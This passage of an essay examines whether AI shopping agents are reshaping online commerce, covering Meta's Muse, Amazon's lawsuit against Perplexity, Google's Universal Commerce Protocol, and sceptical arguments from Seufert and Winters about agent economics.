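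*The Agentic Economy*, a paper by ten researchers at Microsoft Research, considers the whole market instead of a single platform. It imagines that each consumer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. In an "agentic walled garden", a few large companies decide which agents may talk to each other, much as app stores decide which apps people can install. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other, as any browser can open any website. The owner of a walled garden can screen out fraud and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but can also sell priority in the rankings and take a large share of the profits.

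Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between unscripted communication, in which agents understand each other without a fixed format, and unrestricted communication, in which they are allowed to deal with anyone they like. The distinction exposes a weakness in Choudary's idea of coordination without consensus. Language models help with unscripted communication, so a hotel and an agent need not agree on a data format, but they don't give the agent permission to deal with the hotel. An open web would still require many companies and governments to agree on protocols and ways to establish trust, which is the kind of consensus Choudary expects AI to make less necessary.

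*Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* is Rothschild's published comment on the paper by Shahidi and colleagues. He expects consumers to move towards agents they control, which would deal directly with businesses' agents instead of clicking through web pages. But he warns that platforms could preserve their power by restricting which agents can communicate inside their systems. This would be the reverse of strategic commoditisation, because the platform would keep something scarce that technology could have made abundant. Choudary's rule that power follows the scarcest resource still holds, but here that resource is permission, which a company can make scarce without coordinating anything well.

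Both papers support Choudary's view that AI can reorganise markets, but their conclusions about who will benefit are more tentative than his. Both are theoretical and include no measurements of actual markets. Each also has authors whose employers have a stake in the outcome. One has authors at Microsoft, which sells its own assistant. Andrey Fradkin, who co-wrote *The Coasean Singularity?* with four others, works at Amazon, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own. Shahidi told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that platform-provided and user-provided agents are both technically feasible. He expects that firms' decisions about access, and regulators' decisions about which access to protect, will determine which kind prevails, and that the result will be hard to reverse once defaults are set.

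### Agents that answer only to the user

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar want to influence those decisions before that happens. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* calls for "agent advocates", which would represent only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. An advocate would run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see and control what it does with her data. The authors doubt that the market will produce such agents by default, because the large platforms already have the users, data and money, and the newer AI companies want to become platforms themselves.

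Their proposal has three parts. The first is public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. An advocate built on a closed model would be at risk if its supplier changed strategy. Open-weight models reduce that risk, so the releases that Choudary interprets as Chinese industrial policy could also help users escape an American gatekeeper. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar are wary of relying on open-weight models, because companies can write restrictive licences and Chinese developers must obey their government's rules. They want democracies to build public alternatives.

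The second part is a set of open standards, including credentials that identify an agent and whoever is responsible for it. The third is regulation. Competition authorities could forbid platforms from blocking agents from their ordinary pages, and could perhaps require them to offer authorised agents an API. Data portability rules would let users move their information to another agent. Of these measures, portability comes closest to addressing what makes an agent a gatekeeper, which is that users find it hard to leave. It may not be enough, because an agent's knowledge of someone's tastes can be spread across years of conversations and inferences that don't transfer neatly to another company's system.

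The authors concede that a company could build loyal agents and later change its mind, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and that many people may prefer a platform's agent for convenience. They reply that even a partial shift towards advocates would help. They also argue that agents have an advantage over earlier challengers, because one agent can combine several services and so weaken the network effects that keep people on each of them.

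Their plan could still create new gatekeepers. Billions of small deals between agents would need clearinghouses to detect fraud and provide redress, and the authors expect most of these to run on independent servers, much like today's payment systems. They argue that a clearinghouse would not become a platform because it would perform only one function, while a platform bundles many. Choudary's idea of a control point suggests that it could, since Stripe, one of his examples, also began with a single function. If most agents had to use the same clearinghouse, its owner would see who was buying what and could raise its fees. Users would need several competing clearinghouses, or a regulator that limited a single clearinghouse's fees and its use of the records.

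## Does agent-led commerce so far bear him out?

If AI unbundles shopping, as Choudary's framework implies, users' agents should place a visible share of orders. Platforms should lose advertising income or accept a lower take rate, and suppliers should get better terms. These three expectations are inferred, but Choudary himself has claimed a fourth, coordination without consensus.

### How many orders come through agents?

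The most useful published figures concern Muse, a personal assistant that Meta released in early September 2026. Muse connects to a user's calendar, email and other phone functions and can carry out tasks on its own. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by late October. Over a quarter of its users had shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200.

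If 2.5 million people each made one $200 purchase, Muse would have handled about $500 million of orders in about seven weeks. Americans spend more than $300 billion a quarter online, or about $160 billion in seven weeks, so Muse's share would be around 0.3%. It would be higher if people bought more than once and lower if many only browsed. That is a quick start for a new product, but too small to have changed anyone's bargaining position yet.

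Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that few customers shop through outside agents yet. He called the experience "still not great" and said that going straight to a shop was just as convenient. He has an obvious interest in saying so, because Amazon wants people to use its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 million customers used it in the past year. American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't, though people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help. If these figures are any guide, the platform's agent is well ahead of the user's agent.

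OpenAI's attempt to sell inside ChatGPT also went slowly. The company launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, starting with Etsy's American sellers, and Walmart and some Shopify merchants followed. Shoppers could pay without leaving the conversation, and merchants handled shipping and returns. In March 2026 OpenAI retreated and let merchants use their own checkouts, to focus ChatGPT on helping people find products. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said that shoppers bought inside ChatGPT at about a third the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site.

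People were willing to let ChatGPT find a product but preferred to pay a shop they knew, which suggests that search and payment may unbundle at different speeds. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, likewise reported that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, though Muse's early figures show that a minority already does.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

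Orders through agents are also few because Amazon, the largest American online shop, keeps agents out. Its dispute with Perplexity, an AI start-up, has tested how far it can use the law to do so. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next.

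Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its agents were not allowed in the store. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* of entering covertly and refusing to operate transparently. The complaint was about the user-agent string, a line of text that software uses to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed an active agent and let Amazon block it.

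Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and threw it out on 4 August.

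Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, wrote that the federal law punishes a person who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In his view, the user accesses Amazon's computers, and the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's machine and never contact Amazon's directly. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's security expert described only one risk involving a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

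In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) overstates the ruling by concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before the court. He left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely, and whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate entry through its terms of service.

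Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something inconsistent with what its own servers showed (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Smith ruled on a particular set of facts, so new ones could still change the outcome.

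Amazon blocked Muse the same month. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from the assistant, and that it cited security, privacy and transparency. This time Amazon relied on the conditions of use that its customers accept. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains why it had few other options. The hacking law had failed, and robots.txt, a file in which websites tell automated visitors where they may go, can exclude a particular visitor only by name, which Muse did not have.

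Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*. But Jassy said on 17 November that Amazon had not permanently ruled out outside agents and might admit those that give customers a good experience, according to *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. For now, the episode supports Choudary's idea of a control point, because Amazon still controls which agents may shop in its store despite losing its legal argument.

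### What suppliers gain when shops let agents in

Other large sellers have chosen differently. Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, lets Muse users pay through its Shop Pay checkout. Best Buy and Walmart also work with Muse. Walmart sets conditions, including purchase approvals and privacy safeguards, according to Sunil (2026) in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*.

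Walmart has also kept much of its power over what people see. Manic (2026), in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. An agent that could read 200 listings has little advantage if the shop gives it only a short list. The shop's ranking then matters even though nobody looks at its page, and suppliers still have reason to pay for a better position.

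Muse's design may also narrow the choice. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file, first reported by State of Brand, that limits Muse to checking three web stores per request and directs it to favour well-known merchants. Users can buy only products in Meta's own catalogue within the chat. If the file is accurate, Muse may never consider a small merchant with an unusually good kettle. Meta could relax these limits, which may exist partly to save computing costs, but for now they count against the expectation that agents will free suppliers from the large intermediaries.

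The news for suppliers is slightly better on fees. OpenAI reportedly planned to take 4% from Shopify merchants on sales completed in ChatGPT, while Amazon's commission is 15% in many categories. The two charges cover different services, and OpenAI's lower fee did little for merchants once the company retreated from its checkout. Sunny K S writes in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg wants Muse to earn money sooner from transaction fees and subscriptions. None of this has yet forced Amazon to cut its commission.

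Amazon welcomes outside AI that helps merchants supply its marketplace, but refuses AI that would stand between it and the shopper. In September it began offering its Seller Assistant, which helps merchants manage stock and prices, inside other AI tools they already use. The first was Amazon's own Quick assistant, and a beta version was available for Anthropic's Claude, an outside tool (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). Choudary's framework explains this well, since only AI that comes between Amazon and shoppers threatens the position from which Amazon sets terms.

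### Agents still need common standards

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol is directly relevant to coordination without consensus. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and announced it in January 2026. A merchant publishes a machine-readable description of what its shop supports, such as discounts or particular delivery options. The agent compares this with its own abilities, opens a checkout, fills in the order and passes on proof of payment. If something needs the shopper's attention, the agent can send the shopper to the merchant's own page. The merchant remains the seller and keeps its relationship with the customer.

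Companies built the protocol even though language models can already read an ordinary shop page, because reading a page doesn't establish who authorised a payment or who must refund it. The evidence therefore favours the weaker view in Choudary's October 2025 essay, that agents need shared rules, over a strong reading of his claim, under which the protocol should be unnecessary.

A shared protocol may also change who has power. Serving any agent becomes cheaper for every shop, which makes shops easier to substitute for one another. Google, which owns a large search engine and an assistant, gains from that. This fits Choudary's idea of strategic commoditisation, though Google's partners also benefit because they can sell through several agents without building a separate connection for each.

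### Is advertising disappearing or moving?

Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11% in the third quarter of 2026, less than analysts had forecast and half the 22% growth that Mobile Dev Memo gives for 2025, when the business brought in $69 billion. The slowdown appears to fit the inferred expectation, but Muse had at most three weeks to affect the quarter before Amazon blocked it, and it placed few orders. Jassy said that outside agents were not the cause and that he expected growth to return to the high teens in the holiday quarter. If it does, the slowdown will no longer be evidence for the inferred expectation.

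Meanwhile, the companies that own assistants are adding advertisements to them. Google already showed advertisements alongside its AI answers, and in January 2026 it began testing Direct Offers, which lets retailers show discounts in AI Mode, its conversational version of search, to people who seem ready to buy. OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in February and said they would not influence the answers. Google's search revenue, most of it from advertising, rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025, when AI answers were already common.

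So far, there is much clearer evidence that advertising is moving into the assistants than that it is disappearing. Most of these advertisements still depend on a person reading the conversation. They show that advertisers will follow people from a page to a chat, but they do not yet show that advertisers will pay to influence an agent that shops unattended, as Stocker and Lehr expect them to.

Advertising may also lose part of its value when it moves to agents. In Casey Accidental's *When Agents Attack*, Casey Winters, who has worked on growth at Pinterest, argues that marketplaces pay heavily for a new customer because they expect that person to return. Suppose a booking site earns $30 per booking, and a customer who arrives through a search advertisement later makes two more bookings directly. The site could pay up to $90 to attract that customer. If an agent makes each booking and may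 choose another site next time, the site can count only on the first $30. Winters cites the investor Bill Gurley, who for this reason expects hotels and booking sites to pay an agent's owner far less than they now pay Google.

### The sceptical case

Eric Seufert, who runs Mobile Dev Memo, makes the most thorough argument that independent shopping agents will not succeed. His "mirage" objection is more about money than technology, so better agents would not resolve it. He assumes that such an agent earns an affiliate commission, a fixed percentage of each sale it refers. In an advertising auction, by contrast, each seller bids what a customer is worth to it.

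The difference affects which products people see. Suppose two kettles cost $40 each, and the agent earns a 5% commission, or $2, on either. Of the shoppers shown each kettle, 10% buy kettle A and 8% buy kettle B. A's seller makes $4 on each sale, and B's makes $15. The agent earns an average of 20 cents each time it shows A and 16 cents each time it shows B, so it shows A. In an auction, A's seller could afford to bid 40 cents per showing and B's seller $1.20, so B would win. Seufert therefore thinks commissions will push agents towards cheap, popular goods and away from new, premium or specialised ones, which have no sales history or sell to fewer people.

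The arithmetic is sound, but a kettle that earns its seller more profit isn't necessarily better for the buyer. Kettle B may simply be overpriced. The auction selects the product that sellers value most, whereas a user's agent is supposed to find the one its user would value most.

Seufert also objects to the cost. Many merchants keep only about 5% of their sales as profit, so an extra 5% commission could wipe that out. Sellers can lower an advertising bid when margins are thin or raise it to get more customers, but the commission is fixed. This objection is strongest where the commission comes on top of existing advertising. A merchant that now spends $4 on placement to sell a $40 kettle would be better off paying an agent a 5% commission of $2 instead.

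Over time, if assistants use reviews without sending readers to the sites that publish them, fewer people will be paid to write reviews, and the assistants will have fewer reviews to draw on. An independent agent also has less data about a person than an advertising network that tracks purchases across many sites, and it earns nothing from conversations unrelated to buying.

Above all, Seufert doubts that large retailers will cooperate. Amazon uses its records of what people view and buy for advertising, recommendations and pricing, and an outside agent would deprive it of some of those records. He also doubts that shops will have to admit outside assistants, even if people grow attached to them. He argues that the largest retailers can give their own assistants years of purchase records, which he thinks are more useful than old conversations, and that online retail is concentrated enough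 for them to set the terms. Amazon's treatment of Muse and the reported success of Alexa for Shopping both fit his argument well. Walmart's decision fits less well, though Seufert allows that retailers will take part when the extra sales are worth more than what they give up.

Seufert also has a moral objection. He argues that people express themselves by choosing clothes, music or furniture, and that it makes little sense to free them from dull work only to take over how they spend their wages. For toothpaste, a scheduled delivery already works. But many purchases fit neither case. Few people express themselves through car insurance or replacement tyres, and neither suits a fixed monthly order. Seufert approves of agents that do the research and leave the decision to the shopper, and he expects the platforms to supply them.

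Winters is less hostile to agents and more interested in which marketplaces can survive them. He thinks the safest are those that people use often and return to by choice. Frequent use gives a company many chances to make its service better than a general assistant, and people will keep a separate app for something they do every week. A marketplace with a very large market share can also opt out of agents. Amazon has both frequent use and a very large share, while a site where someone books one holiday a year has neither, which helps explain why Expedia welcomes agents and Amazon doesn't.

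He cited Southwest Airlines, which long refused to sell through travel sites, as a company that could stay away, but it began selling on Expedia in 2025. He also doubted that marketplaces could keep agents out, but Amazon has since blocked Muse. For marketplaces that can't opt out, he recommends closer ties with suppliers, even at lower margins, because suppliers could otherwise connect directly to the assistant. That advice is close to Choudary's view that coordination protects a company better than control of the customer interface.

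### A reply from Choudary's framework

The best answer to the sceptics draws on Choudary's ideas, though he has not given it himself. Seufert assumes that the way shopping is funded will not change, and shows that independent agents fit it badly. Choudary's film-editing example suggests that newcomers often fit badly until others rebuild around them. Agents could earn money from sources other than affiliate commissions. OpenAI is testing advertisements and Meta wants subscriptions. Either source of revenue could avoid some of the faults that Seufert finds, though advertising would bring back the conflict between the shopper's interests and those of the agent's owner. Some retailers also have different interests from Amazon's. Walmart and Shopify's merchants can use agents to reach shoppers who would otherwise have started at Amazon.

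How long Amazon can refuse depends on what its customers do when it turns their agents away. On the earlier $40 kettle, Amazon earns $6 in commission and $4 from placement. If it admits the agent, it earns only the $6. If it refuses, it earns the full $10 from shoppers who visit in person and nothing from those who let the agent buy elsewhere. Amazon does better by refusing as long as fewer than 40% of shoppers go elsewhere, and the threshold is higher if it values the data it would lose by admitting the agent.

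Seufert and Winters have good reason to think few of Amazon's regular customers would leave over a purchase such as a kettle. Choudary's framework gives reason to expect that number to rise as more shops accept agents and as shared protocols make agents easier to use. Jassy may see that possibility too. On the same call where he dismissed outside agents, he said Amazon expected to work with them eventually.
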